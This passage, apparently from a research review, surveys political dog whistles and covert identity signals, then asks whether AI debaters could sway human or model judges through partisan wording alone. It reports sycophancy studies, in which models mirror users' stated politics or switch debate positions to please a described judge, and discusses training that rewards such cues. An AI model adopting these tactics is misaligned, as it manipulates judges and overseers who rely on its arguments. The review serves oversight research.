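| General sample, would vote for him | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

The coded phrase improved Pentecostals' first impressions by 0.47 points over the control version and barely changed the general sample's. The openly religious version improved Pentecostals' impressions less and lowered the general sample's by 0.22 points. Albertson attributes this drop to disagreement about whether religious talk belongs in politics. Only about 3% of the Pentecostals thought politicians talked about religion too much, and 85% thought they talked about it too little.

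Pentecostals also preferred the coded version to the openly religious one, although they could tell from both that the candidate was religious. One explanation is that the coded phrase is better evidence of a shared background, since anyone can mention God but only someone who has spent time in such churches is likely to know the hymn. Pentecostals may also just have enjoyed hearing a familiar line.

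Pentecostals' willingness to vote for the candidate changed less than their impressions did. The coded phrase raised willingness to vote by 0.24 points, but the differences between the three versions just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06) and were clearly not significant when the analysis included Pentecostals who didn't know the phrase (p = 0.14). In the general sample, the openly religious version lowered willingness to vote more than it lowered impressions. Willingness to vote was also 0.14 points lower with the coded phrase, which may be chance or may mean that some outsiders found the wording strange.

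These averages give a rough idea of when each version would help a candidate. On first impressions, the coded phrase would raise the overall average if Pentecostals made up more than about 10% of the audience, since 0.47 × 0.1 is about equal to 0.05 × 0.9. The openly religious version would need about 46%. On votes, the thresholds rise to about 37% for the coded phrase and 68% for the openly religious version. All four depend on small differences between averages, so the exact percentages mean little, but the coded phrase needs a much smaller share of Pentecostals on both measures.

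### A signal that outsiders notice but can't prove

Outsiders sometimes recognize a dog whistle and still react to it less strongly than they would to an open statement. Rosemary (Marah) Al-Kire, Clara Wilkins and colleagues found this in four experiments with 4,307 American Christians, reported in *White by Another Name* (2024). They tested whether politicians' claims that Christians face growing discrimination also signal support for white people.

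In the first two experiments, some participants read that Christians feared growing bias against them, and others read nothing. Everyone then estimated how much bias various groups face. White Christians who had read about anti-Christian bias thought there was more bias against white people than those who had read nothing, according to *Claims of 'anti-Christian bias' sound to some voters like a message about race* (2025), an article in The Conversation by three of the researchers. Black Christians' estimates of anti-white bias didn't rise. White Christians apparently connected being Christian with being white in a way that Black Christians did not.

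In the other two experiments, participants read an interview with a fictional local politician who named the community's most pressing issue. White and Black Christians both thought that a politician who named anti-Christian bias would fight harder for white people than one who named the economy. They also found the politician who named anti-Christian bias less offensive than one who complained directly about anti-white bias. The results held whether participants thought the politician was liberal or conservative, so they didn't depend on participants guessing that the politician was a Republican.

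Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation: someone who worries about discrimination against one group may seem likely to worry about discrimination in general, while a politician who talks about the economy gives no such impression. But this can't fully explain the Black participants' responses, because they thought the politician who named anti-Christian bias was less likely to fight for Black people, according to the University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024).

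Black Christians detected the signal too, so the claim was not covert in the strict sense, but it gave the politician deniability. A critic can object to "I will defend white people" by quoting it, whereas a politician who has talked only about bias against Christians can reply that the subject was religious freedom, which may be true. The researchers didn't test intent, and Al-Kire thinks someone like former vice president Mike Pence probably is talking about Christians and sends the racial signal unintentionally.

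Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, argues that dog whistles, general statements of stereotypes and "racial figleaves" all give the speaker plausible deniability. Racial figleaves are remarks, such as "I'm not a racist, but", that give cover to an openly racist one. On Fus-Holmedal's view, manipulative political speech has become more common partly because plausible deniability reduces the risk to the speaker.

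### When a covert signal pays more than an open one

Whether a speaker should hide a signal depends on who is listening. Van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, express this in a simple model. A speaker sends either an overt signal of political identity or a covert one. In-group listeners who pick up the signal like it, and out-group listeners who pick it up dislike it. The expected payoffs are:

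overt = w0 + R[(1 − d)nb − dnc]

covert = w0 + rI(1 − d)nb − rO·dnc

- n is the number of people in the audience, and d is the share of them who belong to the out-group.
- b is what the speaker gains from each like, and c is what each dislike costs.
- R is the probability that a listener from either group picks up an overt signal.
- rI is the probability that an in-group listener picks up a covert signal, and rO is the same probability for an out-group listener.
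- w0 is what the speaker receives just for taking part.

In the overt formula, (1 − d)n is the number of allies and dn the number of opponents, and both groups pick up the signal equally often. A covert signal reaches fewer people in both groups, but it loses more opponents than allies. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the covert signal pays more when

d(R − rO)c > (1 − d)(R − rI)b

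The left side is the cost of the dislikes the speaker avoids, and the right side is the value of the likes the speaker gives up. Van der Does and colleagues estimated the probabilities from their experiment as R = 0.8, rI = 0.6 and rO = 0.5, and set b at 1 cent. If a dislike also costs 1 cent, the condition becomes 0.3d > 0.2(1 − d), so the covert signal pays more once opponents make up more than 40% of the audience. If a dislike costs half a cent, the condition is 0.15d > 0.2(1 − d), and the threshold rises to about 57%. The table gives the payoffs in cents for an audience of ten, leaving out w0.

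| Opponents among ten listeners | Overt, c = 1 | Covert, c = 1 | Overt, c = 0.5 | Covert, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 | −6.4 | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.7 |

Earlier models assumed that outsiders never pick up a covert signal. If that were true (rO = 0), the thresholds would fall to 20% and 33%, so the chance that outsiders pick up the signal greatly affects when it is worth using.

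The negative numbers matter because the model leaves out a third option, which is to say nothing about politics and keep w0. When a dislike costs 1 cent, a covert signal is the best of the three choices if opponents make up between 40% and about 55% of the audience. Above that, silence is best. With the cheaper dislikes, the range is 57% to about 71%. Covert signals are therefore the best choice in fairly mixed audiences, but not in the most hostile ones.

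Hiding a signal also differs in the model from making it deniable. A hidden signal has a lower rO because fewer opponents notice it. A claim about anti-Christian bias did little to escape notice but caused less offense, which is closer to a lower c. A low c also means that open signals do the speaker less harm, so a speaker whose opponents hardly mind has less reason to hide them.

### Do people adapt their signals to the audience?

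To test the model, van der Does and colleagues first had to find covert signals, which is hard because researchers may be outsiders who miss them. They collected tweets from politically engaged accounts in the weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They then asked 1,992 people, from the far left to the far right, to judge each writer's politics and say how negatively they felt about the tweet. A tweet counted as covert if people far from the center recognized its politics and reacted strongly to it, while moderates saw nothing partisan or offensive in it. The researchers picked 80 tweets, half covert and half overt, divided equally between left and right.

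In the main experiment, 481 participants first marked which tweets they liked and disliked. Over eight rounds, they then chose tweets from their own side to share with ten other participants, who included one, four, six or nine out-group members. Each like earned a cent, and each dislike cost either half a cent or a whole cent. For about half the participants, the out-group was the other political side, and for the rest it was a more moderate or more radical part of their own side.

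As the number of political opponents rose from one to nine, participants shared about 5.4 fewer tweets per round. They mostly dropped overt tweets and kept a few covert ones, so the proportion of covert tweets rose. After adjustment for total sharing, covert tweets rose by about 0.7 per round (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99). The large fall in sharing suggests that many people chose to keep quiet, an option the model doesn't include. People who adapted as the model predicts earned larger bonuses.

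Covert tweets drew some dislikes from the other side, but fewer than overt tweets did. They also drew fewer likes from participants' own side. The model's other predictions had less support. The cost of a dislike made no clear difference, perhaps because at most 20 cents depended on it. People also didn't use more covert tweets when the out-group came from their own side, probably because most of the tweets attacked the other party.

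Another explanation of the main result is hard to rule out. A tweet counted as covert only if moderates didn't mind it, so the covert tweets were probably also milder. A participant who only wanted to avoid annoying nine opponents, with no interest in sending a hidden signal, would have chosen the same tweets. Van der Does and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't determine intent. Their selection method may also explain why the covert tweets were so poorly hidden from opponents. They selected tweets that moderates missed but committed partisans on both sides recognized.

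In the experiment, people chose among tweets that others had written. Van der Does and colleagues also compared accounts whose owners wrote their own tweets. Committed partisans' political tweets were more often covert when their followers were less committed than they were. This fits the theory, but it compares different people and doesn't show anyone changing vocabulary for a new audience. More direct support comes from the communication experiments in which people preferred their group's own terms when their goal was to show affiliation. Political professionals have also described making such changes on purpose. In an interview that Saul quotes, the Republican strategist Lee Atwater said that politicians could use an open racial slur in 1954, but by 1968 it backfired, so they talked about "states' rights" and "forced busing" instead, and later about cutting taxes.

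### How a dog whistle loses its cover

A code works only while insiders know it and outsiders don't, and this seldom lasts. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealized life cycle of a dog whistle in terms of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how reliably the intended audience picks up the message, and specificity is how reliably everyone else misses it. They correspond roughly to rI and 1 − rO in the model by van der Does and colleagues.

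A new code has high specificity but low sensitivity, since few insiders have learned it. It becomes more useful as more of them learn it, but the more often people use it in public, the more chances outsiders have to work it out. With dislikes at 1 cent and the other values from the experiment, a covert signal that half of outsiders pick up is better than an overt one when opponents exceed 40% of the audience. If 70% of outsiders pick it up, opponents must exceed 67% of the audience. At 80%, outsiders recognize the code as often as they would an open statement, so it has no advantage over one.

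Some codes soon stop being secret. Van der Does and colleagues mention "Let's go Brandon", which began as a coded insult to President Biden and quickly became a widely understood slogan. The British Conservatives' 2005 election slogan, "Are you thinking what we're thinking?", may never have been very secret. People took it as an appeal to opponents of immigration and publicly debated its possible meanings during the campaign.

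Exposure affects Saul's two kinds of dog whistle differently. Insiders can still read a code after outsiders learn it, so the speaker loses only the protection of secrecy. If Mendelberg is right about the Horton advertisement, a covert-effect dog whistle stops working on its intended audience once it is exposed. Criticism would therefore be a better remedy for covert effects than for codes. When Jackson called the advertisement racist, critics accused him of "playing the race card", but Saul notes that Dukakis began to recover in the polls once people were discussing Jackson's charge.

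An exposed code may also keep some deniability. Many people now know what "88" can stand for, but a person wearing the number may have graduated in 1988. Other expressions stay deniable because innocent speakers still need them. Saul points out in an article from Oxford University Press that the name of the financier George Soros has become an anti-Jewish dog whistle, but people have to use it to discuss what he has done.

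Listeners can then mistake innocent speakers for people using a code. In 2016 the Green Party's presidential candidate, Jill Stein, complained about agencies with ties to "big pharma". She had said she thought vaccines work, but people online accused her of opposing them, because opponents of vaccination often use that phrase. In McCready's terms, these listeners had learned how often anti-vaccine speakers say "big pharma" but may have underestimated how often other critics of drug companies say it too.

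## Language models as readers and writers of partisan wording

Dog whistles work because some listeners know more than others about how a group talks. A language model has learned from more text than anyone could read, so it may recognize partisan wording that most people miss. To sound like a member of the judge's side, an AI debater would also have to infer which side that is and write in that side's vocabulary, possibly without being told to. A model could have one of these abilities and lack the others.

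### Guessing a writer's party

Lee and colleagues, whose human readers identified the party of Reddit users 85% of the time, gave a similar task to two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Without training for the task, each model read a text, named the writer's likely party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

Some texts came from Debate.org, a website where two people argued for and against a proposition. Lee and colleagues used 3,511 members who had stated their party, and counted everything a member wrote in one debate as one text. On Reddit, they counted all of a user's comments in one forum as one text. They left out comments from the two partisan forums they had used to work out the users' parties.

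They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For Republicans, precision is the share of texts labeled "Republican" that Republicans actually wrote, and recall is the share of Republicans' texts that the model labeled "Republican".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Lee and colleagues average the F1 scores for the two parties. Suppose each party wrote 100 texts, and a model labels 80 of the Republican texts and 50 of the Democratic ones "Republican". Precision for Republicans is 80/130 and recall is 80/100, which gives an F1 of 0.70. The F1 for Democrats is 0.59, so the average is 0.64, and the model classifies 65% of the texts correctly. A model that labeled every text "Republican" would be right half the time but score only 0.33, because its F1 for Democrats would be zero. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

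The table gives GPT-4o's scores.

| What GPT-4o judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts on all subjects | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Single texts on non-political subjects | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| Users, from their non-political texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Users, from their political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 on single Debate.org texts and 0.534 on single Reddit texts, which is barely above chance. GPT-4o's scores on single texts are also modest. A listener who knew how often each party said "death tax" in the 2015 House debate would have been 74% sure of a speaker's party after hearing the phrase once, while GPT-4o was right only about two-thirds of the time after reading a person's whole side of a debate. This gap is less surprising given that the Debate.org texts covered topics from religion to music and weren't written by politicians.

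The scores for users are higher because the method pools guesses from several of a person's texts and keeps only the most confident ones. For example, suppose a model reads nine texts by one person. It guesses "Democrat" for five, all with a confidence of 1, and "Republican" for four, two with a confidence of 1 and two with a confidence of 5. A majority vote gives "Democrat", but pooling only the most confident guesses gives "Republican". This works because GPT-4o guessed better when it was more confident. Its F1 was about 0.5 on the texts where it was least confident and above 0.8 on those where it was most confident. On Debate.org, the method used only about 30% of each person's texts.

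### The words that gave writers away

To find out which words helped, Lee and colleagues averaged the model's confidence across all the texts containing each word. Low-confidence words included "penny", "foods" and "car". High-confidence words included "tax", "abortion" and "climate", but also "Tesla" in car forums, "boomer" in entertainment forums and "Taylor Swift" in music forums. GPT-4o's guesses were also more accurate on texts that contained high-confidence words.

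Some of these words are partisan phrases in the usual sense. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" and "Rivian", an electric truck maker, far more than Republicans did. But the parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often on Debate.org, so those words alone could not show which party a writer belonged to. GPT-4o must have relied on what people said about those topics.

This makes the study a weak test of whether models know the parties' rival names for the same thing. If someone argues against a higher minimum wage, a reader has good reason to guess "Republican", whatever words that person uses. A debate judge already knows each side's position, so the study would be more relevant to debates if Lee and colleagues had measured how much the wording adds. In a further check, they removed more of the political content from the non-political texts, and the models still did well.

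Both models are now two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with current ones. GPT-4, an even older model, had already done well on easier material. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use language models, recounts that in Törnberg's test on politicians' tweets, GPT-4 was more accurate than the crowd workers and than the experts, who averaged 83.0%. Current models are generally more capable and probably do better than GPT-4o, but how much better is unknown.

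### Guessing the politics of the person in the conversation

An AI debater would need to infer the politics of its reader, who may write very little. The best evidence on this comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one. They sent an average of 90 messages each. Two models then described each student's political views from these messages. GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate according to 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45%.

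These percentages represent about 27 and 17 people, so the gap between the models could easily differ in another group. Students also rated descriptions of their own views, which is an easier test to pass than matching a guess to their party registration. Still, the students weren't trying to reveal their politics, and a fairly weak model described the views of most of them passably.

Jain and colleagues also asked both models to explain political topics, with and without access to the student's past messages. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations matched the student's views more closely than when it had not, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, even though nobody had asked it to tailor them. The models therefore made some use of what they had inferred, but the ratings measured the viewpoint of the explanations, not their vocabulary.

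Newer systems behave similarly when users state opinions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each scripted user revealed their politics through opinions in small talk, asked a question on a topic such as abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. At the end, the user asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems inferred users' overall ideology from these conversations, and some adapted to it. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT matched its position to that of every kind of user, while xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user.

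The adaptation can extend to subjects the user never raised. In Timoneda's experiment, Grok also accommodated users on gun control after they had discussed only abortion. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) put typical Republican or Democratic statements in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers changed with the politics the statements implied, and one set of recommendations included going to church. The users in all three experiments had given opinions, so none of the experiments tests whether a model can infer the politics of someone who has only written "death tax" where another person would write "estate tax".

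### Recognizing coded terms

A model that can tell a Republican from a Democrat may still miss a code that only a small group uses. Early tests were small. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 300 dog whistles in 2023 and asked a language model for their hidden meanings. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. Mendelsohn and colleagues checked only five examples by hand to see whether models could spot the terms in real sentences.

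de Kock and colleagues ran much larger tests on the language of two extremist forums: Stormfront, which is white supremacist, and Incels, which is misogynistic. A statistical method picked 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Sociologists who study these groups then decided which were in-group terms, mainly by asking whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that its user belonged to the forum. This is close to the definition of an identity signal. They accepted 1,401 words for Incels but only 399 for Stormfront.

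Llama-3.3, the best of seven models, identified in-group terms with an F1 of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. Part of the difference arises because Incels users attach a few familiar pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", to almost anything, so a model can recognize a new term by its form. Without these words, the best score for Incels fell to 0.71. The smaller share of true in-group terms on Stormfront also makes a good score harder to reach.

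Context mattered more for explaining a term than for spotting it. When Llama-3.3 saw only an Incels term and a definition of in-group language, experts judged 44.7% of its explanations correct. With full instructions and ten posts that used the term, the figure was 90.3%. For Stormfront terms it reached only 73.5%, probably because the forum relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning a reader can't work out from the sentence. Stormfront members use "KLASP" for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but Llama-3.3 expanded it as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". Context can also mislead. "Apache" refers to a joke about transgender people, but all ten posts the model saw mentioned real helicopters.

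When the task was only to spot in-group terms, adding example posts made most models accept more words, including more of the ordinary ones. This is probably because the prompt said where the posts came from, and models began to treat any word from an extremist forum as a likely in-group term. A person who had just learned about dog whistles might make the same mistake, as Jill Stein's critics did with "big pharma".

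All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (*Beyond Surface Forms*, 2026) tested three newer ones on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. Most people who write such posts are trying to evade moderation, for example by spelling "cocaine" with symbols or replacing a banned phrase with emojis. The researchers sorted the codes into eleven classes by how they hide their meaning. One class covers ordinary signs that a community has given a new meaning, which is how many dog whistles work.

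The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a post contained coded language, and what share of the coded expressions it found. "With guide" means the prompt included the researchers' eleven classes.

| Model | Posts right, no guide | Posts right, with guide | Expressions found, no guide | Expressions found, with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
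| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 53.4% | 58.9% |

Even the best result leaves about a third of the coded expressions undetected. Scores for whole posts are higher because a model can correctly flag a post after finding only one of several coded expressions in it. The guide helped mostly by making models look for more kinds of code, but it also produced more false alarms for GPT-5.4. An incomplete guide could reduce performance. All three models did worse with one older list of strategies, based on Chinese nicknames for people, than with no guide.

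New terms are a problem for every detector, because people replace a code once outsiders recognize it. Language models have an advantage over programs that learn from lists. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simpler programs on posts collected with some keywords and tested them on posts collected with others, and both were right only about 68% of the time. A language model can detect that a word doesn't fit its sentence even if it has never encountered the code. This helps little with a phrase like "wonder-working power", which does fit its sentence. These studies also don't test political codes that ordinary Republicans or Democrats would recognize.

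### Writing as a partisan on request

In the classic test of whether models can write like partisans, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, play people of different politics and write four-word lists describing the parties. Readers guessed the party behind GPT-3's lists about as well as they did for lists by people (60.1%). As with the human lists, an insult was enough to reveal the writer's party, so the result is better evidence that GPT-3 could express partisan dislike than that it knew each party's names for ordinary things.

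Later work has mostly checked whether a text suits a political label that the reader has already been given, which is easier than naming the label without help. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) had a model write short narratives in the voice of political types such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" and "Outsider Left". Two volunteers read 30 of them and judged that 78.3% clearly reflected the assigned type. This was a very small panel, and both readers came from the researchers' own laboratory.

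Models may also exaggerate the partisanship of the people they imitate. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), a model wrote comments in place of real Reddit users in forums about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton during the 2016 campaign. A GPT model then rated every comment from strongly against the candidate to strongly in favor. It rated the imitations slightly more favorable than the real comments, especially in the Trump forum. If human readers noticed the same difference, they would identify the political side of an imitation more easily than that of a real partisan, but the comments were rated only by another model.

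A good test would give readers texts by people and by a current model, all arguing the same position on the same subject, and ask them to guess each writer's party. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that 1,054 people could not distinguish news written by models from news written by people, but the participants did not judge which party each text's author supported.

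### The vocabulary models use by default

A language model may use partisan wording without being asked to. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested for this with the method that Gentzkow and Shapiro used on newspapers. He picked two sets of 1,000 two-word phrases from speeches in Congress, one typical of each party, and had about twenty chatbots write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then compared how often the chatbots and each party's members used the phrases. His measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and increases as they differ more.

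Every chatbot's wording was closer to the Democrats' than to the Republicans'. Base models, which developers train to follow instructions to make chatbots, leaned the same way but much less. To check that the phrases also indicate political leaning outside Congress, Rozado counted them in a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of each outlet's slant.

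The choice of topics could account for some of the lean. The chatbots had to write about voting rights, among other subjects, and "voting rights" is a Democratic phrase, so merely naming the subject would have made a chatbot's wording look more Democratic. Other Democratic phrases, such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence", may just be more common in everyday English than Republican phrases such as "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". Rozado raises this possibility to explain why an experimental model he had trained on right-leaning text used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, while its left-leaning counterpart used far more Democratic ones. So a model can take a party's positions without picking up much of the vocabulary that distinguishes its members in Congress.

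The chatbots were models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers have since said more about wording. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic lists using neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones among its goals for Claude. One trait it trains for is that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", which is almost a definition of text without an identity signal. The evaluation in the same document doesn't measure this trait. It compares Claude's answers to requests from opposing sides and scores how fully Claude engages with each, whether it acknowledges other views and whether it refuses. A model could score well on all three while always calling the tax the "estate tax". Anthropic also allows developers who build on Claude to give it different views.

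### Do models repeat a user's loaded terms?

When a user asks about "illegal immigrants", a model can repeat the phrase, switch to "undocumented immigrants" or avoid both. It would be simple to count how often models do each, but no study seems to have published this. Existing research covers either repetition in general or changes in political position.

Language models do reuse words from the messages they answer. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that the replies of all sixteen models shared more vocabulary with the previous message than people's replies to the same message did. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found a less uniform pattern when it scored how much of each reply's wording was new to the conversation. People scored 0.757 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model 0.728, so the model reused more, but two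 of Google's Gemma 3 chat models were about level with people. Neither study concerned politics, where a developer may have trained a model to avoid the very words the user chose.

The best political evidence comes from *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models, including the recent GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on pairs of questions about American, British and Australian politics. The questions in each pair differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms shifted the models' positions by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, always toward the side that uses the term in the question. The seven models with public weights gave answers on opposite sides of the issue for 16.9% of the pairs. The three proprietary models did so for 4.2%, and nearly all of those cases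 came from GPT-6 Luna when it had to pick from a list of answers.

The effect was about one point each for gun control and the war in Gaza but, unexpectedly, only 0.28 for immigration, which has the best-known rival terms. Perhaps developers have worked hardest on the most familiar pairs.

It is unclear from these results why the models' answers shifted. A term may act as a frame, since the terms in many of the pairs describe their subject differently. It may also signal which side the user is on. This second explanation is at least possible, because the same models' answers also shifted when users stated their politics outright. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, while race, gender, age and education made little difference.

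Echoed words could account for part of the measured shift. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three of the ten models to score the free-text answers, and those three might have rated an answer as more restrictive just because it repeated "illegal immigrants". Echoing can't account for the whole shift, since most models shifted more when they only had to choose a number.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) also found that replies people wrote with a model's help took on the slant of the post they were answering, even when the post came from the other political side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a stronger effect, "user escalation", in which a model mirrors and amplifies the slant of a question. This was one of the three most common forms of bias in OpenAI's models and occurred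 mainly in response to emotionally charged questions. Strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI found little bias of any kind when questions were neutral or mildly slanted, as a judge's instructions in a debate would normally be.

### When the judge is a model

Some versions of AI debate use a model as the judge, so it matters whether partisan wording sways models too. No good study of this exists. A direct test would have a model judge the same arguments twice, once with "death tax" and once with "estate tax", and count how often the verdict changed.

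Model judges respond to things they should ignore. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The typical model changed 9.7 verdicts in every hundred beyond what chance would produce. The figure for GPT-4o was 8.7, so two years of progress have not removed the problem. Some judges also react to who supposedly wrote a text. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models preferred answers labeled as human-written to ones labeled as model-written, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. Those labels were explicit, though, and a partisan phrase would have a similar effect only if the judge first inferred something about the writer from it.

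In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used loaded language, name-calling, slogans or appeals to fear. The table gives the estimated average ratings when the models answered as a typical social media user, as a left-leaning user and as a right-leaning user.

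| Role | Plain tweets | Tweets with these techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

Loaded wording therefore seems to have counted against a message in the neutral role. However, the tweets with loaded wording also made different claims from those without it, and the right-leaning role may simply have agreed with more of the loaded tweets. The pattern was weaker in news articles. Rating one's willingness to endorse a tweet also differs from deciding which of two arguments is better.

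The assigned role matters in more capable models too. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had models stand in for Republican and Democratic participants who rated the accuracy of headlines. GPT-5.2 rated its assigned side's headlines as more accurate than the other side's, and the gap was 86% as large as among real participants. Llama showed no such preference. If a developer tells a model judge to decide like a conservative voter, the developer may therefore get some of that voter's partisanship along with the voter's values.

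## Could an AI debater signal its side through wording alone?

An AI debater might win verdicts by sounding like someone on the judge's political side without claiming to be. Six things have to be true for this to become a problem, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The debater knows or infers the judge's side. | Good if the judge has expressed opinions, missing if the judge has only used certain words |
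| The debater can write in that side's vocabulary. | Fairly good, though few tests separate vocabulary from opinion |
| The judge notices. | Good for famous phrases, weak for mild ones |
| The judge treats a machine as "one of us". | Good when someone announces the machine's side, missing for wording alone |
| This moves the verdict beyond what the arguments do. | No direct evidence, and mixed indirect evidence |
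| Training on judges' approval rewards the wording, even if nobody intends it. | Plausible from how training works, but nobody has reported a case |

Each step depends on the one before it, so the final effect may be small even if every step holds. If partisan wording convinces 25% of judges that a debater is on their side, and 20% of those judges change their verdict because of it, the wording changes 5% of verdicts. An effect that small could still influence what a model learns over thousands of debates, but only a large experiment would detect it.

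### Tailoring an argument to the judge

Chatbots often adapt their answers to opinions a user has revealed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found similar behavior in models preparing for a debate. They gave four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 that every model answered consistently. They then described a judge whose character clashed with a model's usual answer, such as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice, and asked the model which side it would rather defend. The models often switched to the answer that suited the judge, but rarely switched without a description of the judge.

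Most debate rules assign each debater a position, which prevents this kind of flattery but leaves the debater free to choose its words. The researchers recorded only which position each model chose, so it is unknown whether the models would have changed their wording as readily. The experiment also does not show that switching positions helped a debater win. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to stay objective and not to play the character in the description. On a typical question, it picked the same answer in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing, so style could have had little effect on the outcome.

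Models also use friendly language with readers they know little about. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers then used classifiers to detect nine kinds of social message. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the person who had posted, often with the phrase in the paper's title. Trust was among the rarest of these messages in the human replies that had changed someone's mind.

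The odds of a message about group identity were also about 73% higher in the models' replies than in those successful human ones. But this category is broad, and one of its examples, a remark that some people "are members of their tribe", doesn't identify the writer's own group. The models were also old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The study shows that models can produce social cues without being asked, but not that those cues point to a party.

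### What the debate experiments measured

Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges based on their mainstream or skeptical beliefs about COVID-19, which makes the experiment a good place to look for identity signals. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a factual claim and another argued against it over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In other sessions, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

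Debate protected judges from bad arguments better than a single adviser did. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. The gain in accuracy from debate was about seven points for both groups of judges. (The human judges saw only claims about COVID-19. The researchers tested claims about climate change on model judges alone.)

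The debaters received no description of the human judges, so they could have learned about a judge's politics only from the judge's questions. In a parallel test, Rahman and colleagues had models play the participants, using their demographic details, political leanings and views on COVID-19. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters could read the profile and 77.3% when they couldn't. Tailoring arguments to the judge evidently didn't make verdicts less accurate. But both debaters had the profile, so any advantage from it may have canceled out.

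The researchers also had two models rate which methods of persuasion the debaters used. Pointing to conflicting evidence was the most common, appearing in 67% of debates, while attempts to build rapport were rare. This differs from the friendly replies on ChangeMyView, perhaps because these debaters had reference material and were told to cite it. Building rapport is the method on the list most like identity signaling, but a debater can use either rapport or partisan vocabulary without the other.

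Neither this experiment nor the one with moral dilemmas counted partisan phrases or asked judges which party a debater seemed to belong to. No published experiment appears to have varied a debater's partisan wording while keeping its arguments the same. More broadly, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers have rarely studied how people's tendency to favor information that fits their beliefs affects methods of supervising AI.

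The closest thing to a direct test is the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which jargon, extra length and similar techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 points. The stories' facts and the opponent's speeches stayed the same. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The result supports the general claim that presentation can move human judges, but it gives little indication of how large any one cue's effect would be. Partisan wording could have a weaker effect than all four techniques.

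### Can a machine be "one of us"?

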